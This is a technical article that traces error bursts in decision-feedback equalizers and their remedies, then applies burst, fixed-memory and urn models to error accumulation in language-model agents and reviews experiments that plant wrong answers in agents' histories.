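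*Low-Complexity Soft-Decision Detection for Combating DFE Burst Errors in IM/DD Links* (Wu, Liga and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the reliability formula as a heuristic without a rigorous derivation. In its simulations with four signal levels, weighting gave a gain of about 0.3 dB in signal-to-noise ratio before error correction.

### Delayed decisions

A decision-feedback equalizer decides each symbol immediately and treats its echo only as interference. The echo also carries information about the symbol, which a receiver can use if it delays its decision. Maximum likelihood sequence estimation does this by comparing whole sequences of symbols and choosing the one that makes the received signal most likely. For Gaussian noise, this is the sequence with the smallest sum of squared differences between the expected and received values.

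Take the alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 with h = 0.8, and suppose noise moves the first value to −0.1 after the receiver has removed the previous echo. The next three values, free of noise, are −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. An ordinary equalizer gets all four symbols wrong. The running sums for its sequence and the true one are:

| Symbols received | True sequence | Equalizer's sequence |
|---|---|---|
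| 1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.29 |

The wrong sequence fits better than the correct one until the fourth symbol. A receiver that keeps both until then gets all four symbols right, including the first.

The number of possible sequences doubles with every binary symbol, but the receiver can discard most of them. If the echoes last for L symbols, two candidates that agree on the last L symbols produce the same echoes from then on. The one that fits the received signal worse will stay worse whatever symbols follow, so the receiver drops it. This method, the Viterbi algorithm, keeps one candidate for each combination of the last L symbols, or M^L candidates with M signal levels. When L is 4, the receiver keeps 16 candidates with two levels, 256 with four and 4,096 with eight.

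Engineers therefore often let an equalizer remove most of the interference and use sequence estimation for the rest. In *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission*, St-Arnault, Bernal and colleagues (2025) added the shortest possible sequence estimator to a decision-feedback equalizer in an optical link. This reduced the error rate by a factor of 6.4 at the highest symbol rates. The benefit varies with the channel and the signal. In *Advanced 400G-SerDes Modulations and Equalizers for GPU Cluster in AI Era*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulated links between graphics processors. On the channel with the least loss, a four-level signal needed a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.8 dB with decision feedback and 29 dB with sequence estimation. An eight-level signal needed 33 dB and 32.5 dB, respectively.

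Wu and colleagues reduce the computation by tracking only whether the equalizer's last decision was right, one level too high or one level too low. With eight levels, this cuts the complexity by up to 94% compared with a full Viterbi-type search, with a loss of 0.18 dB. With four levels, the loss is about 0.3 to 0.4 dB.

Zhou and colleagues tested weighted feedback and sequence estimation together on an 18.8 km commercial cable between two islands in the South China Sea. The cable almost completely suppresses four frequencies within the signal's band. Decision feedback can restore them, but a noisy stretch then causes bursts of errors. Weighted feedback cut the longest run of wrong decisions from 10 to 5 and raised the share of isolated errors from 65.7% to 86.9%. But without sequence estimation, it did worse than the ordinary equalizer because it only partly restored the lost frequencies.

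Sequence estimation made up for this weakness. After the ordinary equalizer, it improved the signal quality (a measure calculated from the error rate) by less than 1 dB, because it couldn't correct the long runs of errors. After the weighted equalizer, it improved the quality by about 5 dB, and the longest run of errors fell to 2. The final quality was up to 2.9 dB better than with ordinary feedback. A component that makes more errors can be the better choice if the next stage can correct them. The drawback is the extra computation, since the estimator covered 14 past symbols, which gives 16,384 candidates by the M^L rule.

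### Moving the subtraction to the transmitter

Tomlinson-Harashima precoding moves the feedback filter to the transmitter, which has an exact record of the symbols it has sent and subtracts their echoes in advance. No decision depends on an earlier one, so an error can't spread. IEEE 802.3's *Multi-Vendor Agreement on Precoder Proposal* (2004) credits the idea to Tomlinson in 1971 and to Harashima and Miyakawa in 1972.

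With one echo, the transmitter sends the new symbol minus h times the last value it sent. These values can become large, and they can grow without limit if the echo is stronger than the symbol. The transmitter therefore folds each value back into a fixed range by adding or subtracting a multiple of the range's width. Suppose h = 0.8, the range runs from −2 to 2, and the last value sent was −1.5. To send +1, the transmitter calculates 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, which is outside the range, and subtracts 4 to get −1.8. The echo adds −1.2, so −3 arrives. The receiver folds −3 back into the range by adding 4 and recovers +1.

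Folding requires some extra power. In *Trellis and Convolutional Precoding for Transmitter-Based Interference Presubtraction*, Yu, Varodayan and Cioffi (2005) put the main loss at about 1.53 dB at high signal-to-noise ratios, or roughly 40% more power.

The transmitter must also know the channel, which is a stricter requirement. *Reconfigurable Structures for Direct Equalisation in Mobile Receivers* (2014) notes that this limits precoding to channels that are fixed and known, or to systems in which the receiver can report back to the transmitter. The standard for 10-gigabit Ethernet over copper cable uses such reports. According to the slides *10GBASE-T*, the link first trains with a decision-feedback receiver, then moves the feedback filters to the transmitter before carrying data.

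The designers of that standard had another reason to avoid decision feedback, which is that the equalizer needs each decision immediately. An error-correcting code uses many received symbols to decide each one, so its reliable decisions come too late. In *Precoder Based 10GBASE-T Architecture Proposal* (2004), Powell called zero-delay decisions "irreconcilable with basic idea of channel coding". If the equalizer instead feeds back decisions made before error correction, many of them are wrong, because strong codes are designed to work with noisy signals. In a simulation of a 100-meter cable for IEEE 802, the same code needed less than a twelfth as much power with precoding as with decision feedback, a difference of more than 11 dB.

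*Cyclic-Coded Integer-Forcing Equalization* (Ordentlich and Erez, 2012) describes a different method that can resolve the conflict when only the receiver knows the channel. It lets the receiver decode a whole block before feeding any decisions back.

### Correcting bursts afterwards

A system can also correct the equalizer's errors afterward. An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols that a decoder uses to recover the correct symbols. Austin noted that one code of the time could correct every burst if the error-free gap between bursts was at least three times as long as the longest burst. Engineers were already building equipment to correct bursts of up to 1,000 symbols.

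Austin concluded that the code would have made transmission virtually error-free, since the gaps between bursts were usually far longer than the bursts. But gaps vary in length. If bursts last up to 20 symbols and a first error occurs once in 10,000 symbols, about 0.6% of gaps will be shorter than the required 60 symbols.

Modern cable links mostly use Reed-Solomon codes, which group bits into units and can correct a unit whether one of its bits is wrong or all of them are. Yang, Shahramian and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Statistical Modeling Approach for FEC-Encoded High-Speed Wireline Links* that engineers chose these codes partly because decision feedback causes bursts of errors. A common Reed-Solomon code has blocks of 544 ten-bit units and can correct up to 15 units per block. With four-level symbols, which carry two bits each, it can correct any single burst of up to 71 symbols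 if the rest of the block has no errors.

Bursts still limit how much a better signal reduces decoding failures. Suppose a code corrects up to four units per block, and errors before decoding occur at a low rate p. If the errors are independent, decoding fails only when at least five fall in one block, so the failure rate is proportional to p⁵, and halving p makes failures 32 times rarer. If a small fraction of errors grow into bursts too long for the code to correct, the rate of failures from those bursts is proportional to p, and halving p only halves it. Yang and colleagues found both patterns in their model, with long bursts causing most failures at low error rates.

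Interleaving spreads a burst over several blocks. For example, the transmitter can take units from three blocks in turn, so each block gets about a third of the burst. The receiver has to wait for all three, which triples the delay. Reuter and colleagues measured how much interleaving can be replaced by better feedback. With a simple code, their modified equalizer needed about 2 dB less signal than the ordinary one to reach an error rate of one in a million. To match it, the ordinary equalizer needed an interleaver twice the size, which made the delay about four times as long.

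Another technique shortens bursts without adding much delay. With four levels numbered 0 to 3, the transmitter sends each new number minus the last number sent, modulo 4. The receiver adds each pair of successive decisions, again modulo 4, to recover the data. When the first echo is positive, the errors in a burst usually alternate between one level too high and one too low. In the sums they cancel, leaving one error at the start of the burst and one at the end. An isolated error also becomes two, so the method makes things worse on a noisy link where most errors are isolated. (Engineers call this precoding too, but it doesn't remove any echoes.)

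If the decoder can't correct a block, the receiver can request it again. *Predict Before Replay* (2026) describes how, on links between processors, later data has to wait while the receiver detects the damage and requests another copy. *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) models links that combine error correction, a checksum and a limited number of retransmissions. Such a link can still fail if the checksum misses an error, so that wrong data passes as correct, or if the link runs out of attempts and drops the data.

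That model assumes that symbol errors within a block are independent, so it leaves out bursts. *Predict Before Replay* describes testing fast electrical links with only independent errors as incomplete, and names decision feedback as one source of bursts. Its model alternates between a good state with few errors and a bad state that persists for a while.

### Known symbols

Transmitters regularly send training symbols that the receiver already knows, mainly so that it can measure the channel and set its filter weights. During training, the receiver can put these symbols into the feedback register instead of its own decisions. Once they fill the register, it contains no earlier errors, and any error burst ends.

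With a register of 20 decisions, sending 20 known symbols after every 1,000 data symbols would take up about 2% of the link's capacity. No error burst could then continue past the next set of known symbols, even on a channel where the mean recovery time would otherwise approach the limit of two million symbols. Zhou and colleagues used 5,000 training symbols in each frame of 82,240, or about 6%. Their register held only 51 decisions, so most of the training served to set the weights.

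Known symbols clear the register, but wrong decisions that the receiver has already passed on stay wrong unless a code or a retransmission corrects them.

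## Applying the equalizer model to a language-model agent

The table matches the parts of a decision-feedback equalizer to those of an agent. The comparison is original, and so are the calculations that follow unless credited to a source.

| Equalizer | Agent |
|---|---|
| Decision about one symbol | One step: output, action and observed result |
| Wrong decision | Step with a new mistake |
| Feedback register | Earlier steps in the context |
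| Length of the register | Number of earlier steps that the harness keeps |
| Feedback weight | Influence of past errors on the next step |
| Noise | Other causes of error, such as a misleading web page or chance in the model's choice of tokens |
| Known symbols | Verified facts that the harness inserts, such as a test result |

An engineer sets an equalizer's feedback weights and knows them exactly. In an agent, the influence of past errors depends on the model's training and the kind of error, so researchers can only estimate it.

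### Where the match fails

The equalizer's register has a fixed length, so enough correct decisions in a row always clear it of errors. An agent's context grows until the harness shortens it, so an error from step 3 may still be there at step 300. Correct steps dilute the error but do not remove it. If the harness replaces old steps with a summary, the summary may repeat the error.

On random data, a binary equalizer also has at least an even chance of getting each decision right, whatever errors its register holds. An agent has no such minimum, because it picks from a huge number of possible outputs, and its chance of a correct step after an error can be close to zero.

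An equalizer never returns to a decision, but an agent can revise old steps, for example by rewriting a faulty function or withdrawing a wrong conclusion. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on tool use and had a stronger model judge the records. Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

The largest difference is that an agent's actions change the world, while a receiver's decisions have no effect on the symbols the transmitter sends next. After an agent has deleted the wrong file, its next steps are harder even if its context contains no trace of the mistake. Retrying is also riskier for an agent, because it may carry out the same action twice, whereas a receiver that requests a damaged block again loses only time. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries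 after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. Some effects are also permanent, such as a message the recipient has already read.

No single model covers all of this. Each of the four below keeps some features of an agent and leaves out others.

### Errors that depend only on the last step

Suppose that the chance of an error is e after a correct step and s after a wrong one, and that nothing earlier matters. This corresponds to a register that holds one decision. A burst continues with probability s at each step, so its mean length is

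1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

By the same reasoning, a stretch of correct steps lasts 1/e steps on average. The long-run share of wrong steps is the mean burst divided by the mean burst plus the mean correct stretch, which simplifies to

e / (e + 1 − s)

With e = 0.02 and s = 0.5, the mean burst is two steps and about 4% of steps are wrong. If s is 0.9, the mean burst is ten steps and about 17% are wrong. The chance of a run with no errors is the same in both cases, because it depends only on e.

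For a given average error rate, clustering makes flawless runs more common because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs. An agent that errs independently on 10% of its steps has a 12% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right. If s is 0.6, an e of about 0.044 gives the same average error rate, but the chance of 20 correct steps in a row rises to 38%.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of how language models lose track in long reasoning, gives an idea of realistic values. Models erred on 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. An error was thus nearly three times as likely after a wrong step, but by the formulas above the mean burst is only 1.1 steps and the long-run error share 3.3%, so a large relative increase in risk does not imply long bursts. The increase is only a correlation, and some of it may come from hard stretches of the task rather than from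 the earlier errors.

### A memory of fixed length

Now suppose that the harness keeps only the last n steps in the context. After an error, the agent needs n correct steps in a row before its context is clean again. Let c be the chance that a step is correct while the context still contains an error. The coin-tossing argument for the equalizer's register applies here too, with c as the chance of success, so the mean recovery time is

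T(n) = [T(n−1) + 1] / c

Starting from T(0) = 0, this gives

T(n) = (c⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − c)

For c = 1/2 it reduces to the equalizer's guessing limit, 2^(n+1) − 2. The table shows the mean number of steps to recovery.

| Steps kept in the context | c = 0.9 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 19 | 42 | 411 |
| 20 | 72 | 429 | about 68,000 |

An agent may never recover in practice from an error that seems to impair it only moderately. If it still gets 60% of its steps right after the error (c = 0.6) and has a memory of ten steps, its mean recovery time is 411 steps, which is longer than many whole runs. A binary equalizer with a register of ten takes at most 2,046 symbols to recover on average, but an agent's mean recovery time has no such limit. If c falls to 0.3, the mean is about 242,000 steps.

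Shortening an agent's memory can lower c, because an agent that has forgotten its instructions or an earlier test result will make more mistakes. Recovery can then take longer, even though the table seems to favor short memories. With a memory of five steps and c = 0.6, recovery takes 30 steps, longer than with a memory of ten steps and c = 0.9.

The formula treats c as constant, although an agent is probably more likely to err when its context holds several errors than when it holds one. The lowest possible value of c gives an upper bound on the mean, as in the bounds for long registers. The formula also counts an agent as recovered once the text is clean, regardless of what the agent has done to files or accounts in the meantime.

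### A memory that keeps growing

In both models so far, the agent forgets its distant past. *The Deterministic Horizon: Impossibility Results as Design Specifications for Trustworthy AI Systems* (2026), a longer work with the same main title as the study of reasoning above, also models reasoning as a Markov chain. It includes the caveat that language models read the full context, which creates dependencies that such a chain leaves out.

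The opposite extreme is an agent that keeps every step. Let x be the share of steps so far that are wrong, and let f(x) be the chance that the next step is wrong. After n steps, n·x of them are wrong, so the expected share after one more step is

[n·x + f(x)] / (n + 1) = x + [f(x) − x] / (n + 1)

The share therefore tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and to fall where it is smaller. If the graph of f crosses the diagonal y = x from above to below as x increases, the share tends to move toward the crossing from both sides. If it crosses from below to above, the share tends to move away. The divisor n + 1 makes each change smaller than the last, so early steps have the most influence.

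This is a well-known problem in probability theory. *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1980) studies an urn that gains one ball at a time, red with probability f(x) and black otherwise, where x is the share of red balls. It proves that if f is continuous, the share converges with probability one to a point where f(x) = x. If f also stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive chance of settling at any such point where the slope of f is below 1, so that f crosses the diagonal from above, and no chance of settling where the slope is above 1, so that f crosses from below.

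A curve may touch the diagonal without crossing it. According to *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, whether the share can settle at that point depends on how steeply the curve approaches the diagonal.

Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, has already applied the theorem to errors in a growing memory. The simplest version has a linear f:

f(x) = a + b·x

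Here a is the error rate with a clean history, and b is the influence of past errors. If a is above 0 and a + b is below 1, the line starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it crosses exactly once. The run settles at an error share of a/(1 − b), whatever happened at the start. For example, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.6, it settles at 5%.

The error share can take a very long time to reach the settling point. By Franchini's formula, the error share's distance from that point shrinks by a factor of (n₀/n)^(1−b) when a run grows from n₀ to n steps. In the example above, if five of the first ten steps are wrong, the error share is still about 23% after 100 steps and 12% after 1,000. The run has to become 5.7 times as long to halve the distance, or 1,024 times as long if b = 0.9. So an agent may not recover within any realistic run, even if the model has a single, harmless settling point.

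Franchini also considers a filter that keeps some wrong items out of the memory. In one example, where f(x) = 0.08 + 0.75x, the share of wrong items in the memory settles at 32% without a filter and at 2.3% with one that admits 20% of wrong items and 90% of correct ones. If errors occurred 32% of the time and had no influence on later ones, the same filter would leave 9.5%. Feedback increases the benefit because each error that the filter stops would have caused others.

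### Low and high error rates in the same agent

An S-shaped f can cross the diagonal three times. Suppose, with invented values, that the chance of an error is 5% while errors make up less than 20% of the context, then rises in a straight line to 80% when they make up 40%, and stays there. The crossings are at 5%, about 25% and 80%. The run can settle at 5% or 80%, and the crossing near 25% is the threshold between them.

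A run that settles at 80% is in runaway failure, because its errors keep the share high and the high share causes more errors. If 80 of the first 100 steps are wrong, the agent would need 215 correct steps in a row to get below the threshold, and each of the first hundred or so has a 20% chance of being correct. An agent with a fixed memory is certain to recover eventually as long as c is above zero, but one with a growing memory may never recover.

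The same agent can end up in either state, and early errors largely decide which. If the first step is wrong, the error share is 100%. The next four steps would all have to be correct to bring it down to 20% by step five, and the chance of that is 1.4%. An agent with five errors in its first 100 steps would have to make 28 more in a row to cross the threshold.

In this model, correct steps at the start of the context protect the agent. If the context begins with 20 worked examples, all correct and in the same form as the agent's own steps, the agent has to make seven wrong steps in a row to cross the threshold.

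All this assumes that correct steps dilute the effect of errors. However, the formula for runaway errors in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* uses the number of past errors instead of their share of all steps. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in its first 20 steps and then takes 180 correct steps. The share falls from 50% to 5%, but the number remains ten. If the risk depends on the number, the 180 correct steps have not reduced it.

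### What the urn model needs from data

Evidence from one simple task suggests a memory between fixed and growing. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had language models translate DNA sequences letter by letter, then altered earlier letters in the answers and had the models produce the next letter again. The result depended about twice as strongly on the share of errors in the whole answer as on the share in the last ten letters. By these figures, one error among the last ten letters of a 100-letter answer does about six times as much harm as one older error, but 90 older errors do more harm than ten recent ones.

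These measurements don't establish a second, high settling point. For one to exist, f must cross the diagonal from below, so its slope must exceed 1 somewhere. The measured effect was nonlinear, but its average slope over the full range was only about 0.42. The curve for a particular model could still have a steeper part.

Unaltered answers can give a misleading impression of f, because a weak model on a hard task makes many errors both early and late, even if none causes another. In Amit and colleagues' data from more than 50 models, the next item was right only about half the time once 15% of earlier items were wrong. Taken as f, this would put the curve far above the diagonal at that point. Even without feedback, if half of all runs had a constant error rate of 2% and the other half a constant rate of 80%, plotting the error rate on the next item against the share of errors so far would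 produce an S-shaped curve.

The two explanations are mathematically identical when f(x) = x and the memory starts with one correct and one wrong item. The share can then settle at any value, and Franchini notes that the resulting sequences have exactly the same probabilities as independent errors at a rate drawn at random for each run, with all rates equally likely. No number of ordinary records could distinguish the two explanations, so a researcher has to change the history and observe what happens.

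### Failures with no way back

In the urn model, an agent can continue indefinitely, however many errors it makes. Wang and colleagues' three-state model, described earlier, also includes irreversible failure. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability b.

To find the mean number of steps before failure, note that a clean run lasts 1/q steps before it becomes contaminated. The contaminated spell then ends in failure with probability b/(r + b), so a run has (r + b)/b such spells on average. Each spell lasts 1/(r + b) steps. Multiplying and adding gives

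mean survival = (r + b) / (b·q) + 1/b

The last term means that the agent spends an average of 1/b steps contaminated before it fails, regardless of r. Recovery splits this time into more spells, with a clean stretch before each one. The table uses Wang and colleagues' illustrative values, q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. Its last column shows how many steps it takes, late in a long run, for the chance of survival to halve.

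| Recovery chance r | Mean number of contaminated spells | Mean survival in steps | Steps to halve survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 87 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 187 | 127 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 387 | 266 |

Each increase of 0.05 in r adds 33 steps to the mean, but even the highest possible r, 0.95, gives a mean of only 687 steps. This is because every contaminated spell lasts at least one step and carries a 5% risk of failure on that step. Raising the mean further would require preventing errors from entering or making their consequences less severe. Starting from r = 0.2, halving q raises the mean from 187 to 353 steps, halving b raises it to 340, and doubling r raises it to 320.

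Which change is best in practice depends on how much money and effort each one takes, which the model leaves out. The model also treats all contamination as equally dangerous. In the account-renaming run, the agent could have changed the name back at any time, and the main harm was wasted time. An agent with access to payments could fail irreversibly on the same step as its first error, with no contaminated period in which to recover.

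### The claim of an intrinsic limit

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that a single uninterrupted chain of reasoning has a maximum reliable length, however simple the task. Consider a question with two possible answers. Let ρ be the advantage over guessing that an ideal observer would have in reading the right answer from the model's internal state. Liao's theorem puts a limit on this advantage after L steps:

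ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀·η^L

Here ρ₀ is the advantage at the start and η is a constant below 1. The reasoning becomes unreliable when ρ falls below some threshold τ, at the latest after

L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / ln(1/η)

steps. With η = 0.95, ρ₀ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, that is about 31 steps.

The theorem describes a process whose internal state has limited capacity and picks up some noise at every step. The process follows a single path without branching, backtracking or resets, and receives no outside information that could remove the accumulated uncertainty. The exponential decay comes from a further assumption, contraction, which means that every step makes any two probability distributions over internal states harder to tell apart by at least the factor η. Liao acknowledges that contraction is assumed rather than derived from how language models work.

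This assumption fails for a model that reads its full context. The context contains the task description, and each step adds text without changing that description. Two tasks with different right answers therefore still have different contexts after 1,000 steps, and an ideal observer could tell them apart as easily as at the start. A real model may stop making good use of the task description in a long context, or the harness may drop it. Either could cause a decay, but its rate would have to be measured.

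Contraction also doesn't imply that accuracy falls. The two-state model with e = 0.03 and s = 0.8 contracts with η = s − e = 0.77. After ten further steps, an agent that started with a correct step has an 88% chance of being right, and one that started with an error has an 81% chance. Both probabilities approach 87%. The difference disappears because the agent recovers from the error.

This matters for the theorem because Liao's proof sketch measures how well one can tell correct trajectories from incorrect ones. When the two become indistinguishable, both may be wrong or both may be right. For example, an equalizer that recovers from an error loses all trace of it. An agent that forgets its starting state can't recover the answer if the only copy was there, but forgetting helps if the agent forgets a mistake and can read the task again.

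Liao supports the theorem with three sets of experiments, two of which don't involve a language model. In one, an agent must find a single correct sequence of L actions by chance, so the difficulty grows exponentially with L by design. In the other, a simulated walker moves along a line of L positions, with random reversals and a trap that sometimes inverts the walker's previous move. Reversals alone don't cause collapse. If 10% of moves go backward, the walker still advances 0.8 positions per move on average and covers 100 positions in about 125 moves.

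The third experiment tested Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in TextWorld, a set of text-based games in which the player moves between rooms. The ordinary agent kept going back and forth between a few rooms, while an agent with periodic resets and a rule against repeating moves explored more. To make the comparison fair, Liao stored the model's answer for each combination of room and available actions and reused it for both agents. An agent that returns to a room with the same actions available therefore gets the same answer. If the stored answers for two rooms each send the agent to the other, it will keep moving between them forever. The experiment shows that a rule against repetition breaks such loops, but it can't show that noise built up over a long chain of reasoning.

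A version of the argument is sound for agents that can fail irreversibly. In the three-state model, survival falls exponentially in the long run for every value of r in the table. But the time it takes to halve ranges from 23 steps without recovery to 266 with r = 0.5, so the limit depends on how the agent and its harness handle errors. Liao leaves tools and external memory to future work, and most agents use at least one of them.

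Liao's advice to divide long reasoning into short segments with resets between them doesn't depend on the theorem. The models with fixed and growing memory both give reasons to limit how long errors stay in the context, and resets do this if they don't carry the errors over.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It defines error at the level of complete claims, so the measured error can fall when a later claim corrects an earlier one. Its results on how errors grow apply to a fixed combination of model, decoding rule, type of prompt and evaluator, and do not follow from the architecture alone. On that view, a reliable length measured for one agent on one kind of task does little to predict the reliable length for another agent or kind of task.

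## Testing for self-conditioning by planting errors in the history

A researcher can test whether earlier errors cause later ones by writing the history instead of letting the model produce it. Two copies of the same model continue the same task from histories that differ only in how many earlier answers are wrong. If the copy given more wrong answers does reliably worse, those answers are the cause.

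### How to set up the test

The task must have steps that a program can check, because language models judging the runs can miss much of the effect of a planted error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared 1,085 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, but in one of them an argument in the agent's first tool call was replaced with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. When a program recomputed the right answers and checked the runs against them, the error rate was 52.4% without the replacement and 74.5% with it, an increase of 22.1 percentage points. When three language models judged the same runs from a short description of each task, the increase was 2.5 points.

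The researcher then writes histories in the same format as the model's own answers, with chosen shares of wrong answers, such as 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The planted errors must be of the same kind as the errors counted later. Suppose the task is a running sum and a random 10% of the totals in the history are wrong. Each wrong total makes the changes just before and after it wrong, so about 19% of the changes between consecutive totals are wrong. If the researcher later scores the model on whether it changed the total correctly, the planted error rate is 19%, not 10%.

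All the histories need to be the same length, because a shorter context can itself improve accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or that word repeated to the length of the original reply. In 264 conversations, the final score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter context did not explain the gain. But many of the replaced replies were not wrong, so the result concerns the influence of a model's own text in general.

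Finally, the researcher measures accuracy at the same later step for every history and repeats this many times. An average over the rest of the run would be harder to interpret, because the model's new answers change the share of errors in the context.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task so that a model could fail only in carrying out the steps. The prompt supplies all the necessary knowledge in a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a value from −99 to 99. The model also receives the plan, as one word per turn. It looks up the word's value, adds it to the running total and writes down the new total without any working.

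Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families first ran without interference. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. If errors were independent, that would mean an accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, but per-turn accuracy actually declined as the runs went on. The models were almost perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone, even over long sequences, so the main difficulty was keeping track of the total.

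To find out why accuracy declined, researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below the first-turn level even when the history was entirely correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Both the length of the history and self-conditioning therefore contributed to the decline.

Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues link self-conditioning to the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is stronger in larger models.

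Qwen3 models with thinking enabled behaved differently. In this mode, a model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may have weakened its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way.
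- The harness removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model may approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. If the second is right, the protection could disappear in an agent harness that keeps earlier reasoning in the context, as Codex does. It could also disappear in a task where the model has to rely on its earlier answers. In the running-sum task, the model can ignore those answers because all the words are still in the context and it can add up their values again.

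Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the history because the models stopped reasoning without it. This result fits either explanation, since these models had neither the special training nor a history free of earlier reasoning.

### The remedies they tried

Sinha and colleagues tested three ways to reduce self-conditioning. The most successful was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. With Gemma3 12B, the smaller the window, the longer the model kept going, which agrees with the fixed-memory model. A short window works well here because the next turn needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word, but most real tasks need more of their history.

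They also told models to recheck the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks filled the context window. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved. They often reasoned for too long and made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Majority voting helped only slightly, and step-by-step reasoning worked much better. For voting, Gemma3 12B produced enough answers at each turn to use as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning, and the most common answer counted. One likely reason voting helped so little is that every answer came from the same model reading the same history, so the answers tended to share the same errors.

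### From a falling curve to a threshold

A fall in accuracy shows that self-conditioning exists, but not that it leads to runaway failure. Plotting the error rate at the later step against the share of planted errors gives an estimate of the curve f from the urn model. The points where f crosses the diagonal show where a long run can settle and whether there is a threshold for runaway failure.

The following results are invented:

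| Planted errors in the history | Error rate at the later step |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 78% |

Straight lines between these points cross the diagonal at about 8%, 23% and 74%. A run of this agent could settle at 8% or at 74%, and the threshold between them is 23%. The curve is flat for a model whose error rate is the same after every history, like the Qwen3 thinking models. It crosses the diagonal only once, at the model's ordinary error rate, so there is no threshold.

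Finding a threshold takes far more data than detecting self-conditioning. At 20% planted errors, the measured rate of 18% is just below the diagonal, but with 100 histories its standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above it. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,500 histories for that row alone. Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and 20 to 50 for the largest models, which is enough to detect a steep decline but not to locate a threshold.

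The curve may also change with the length of the history, so the test needs repeating at several lengths. The share of errors is a crude measure of the history, because a few replies can matter much more than the rest. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing.

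### Errors that persist without spreading

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking disabled, received 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of doing the other work. The counter was never wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps). Serval considers this consistent with the running-sum result, because the counter only goes up by one, while the sum requires a lookup and an addition at every turn.

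Serval then planted a single error shortly after step 100 by changing the counter in the model's latest line to a value 10 too high. The model correctly added one at every step, so the counter was still 10 too high in all 20 runs when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, the model made no new errors. It also did not correct the planted one, so there was step recovery but no task recovery. When Serval put the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

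Irrelevant text affected counting much more than local processing (the code and the addition). A block of it before each record caused counter errors in all 20 runs. The error rate for local processing was 0.58% with the block and 0.77% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A single score for each step can hide this contrast. Serval's original scoring gave each line only one label, so once the counter was wrong, the label couldn't show whether the code or the sum was also wrong.

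In a further 200-step test with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when a reminder of the true count came before every message, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from a program that always had the true count, and few real harnesses have such a program.

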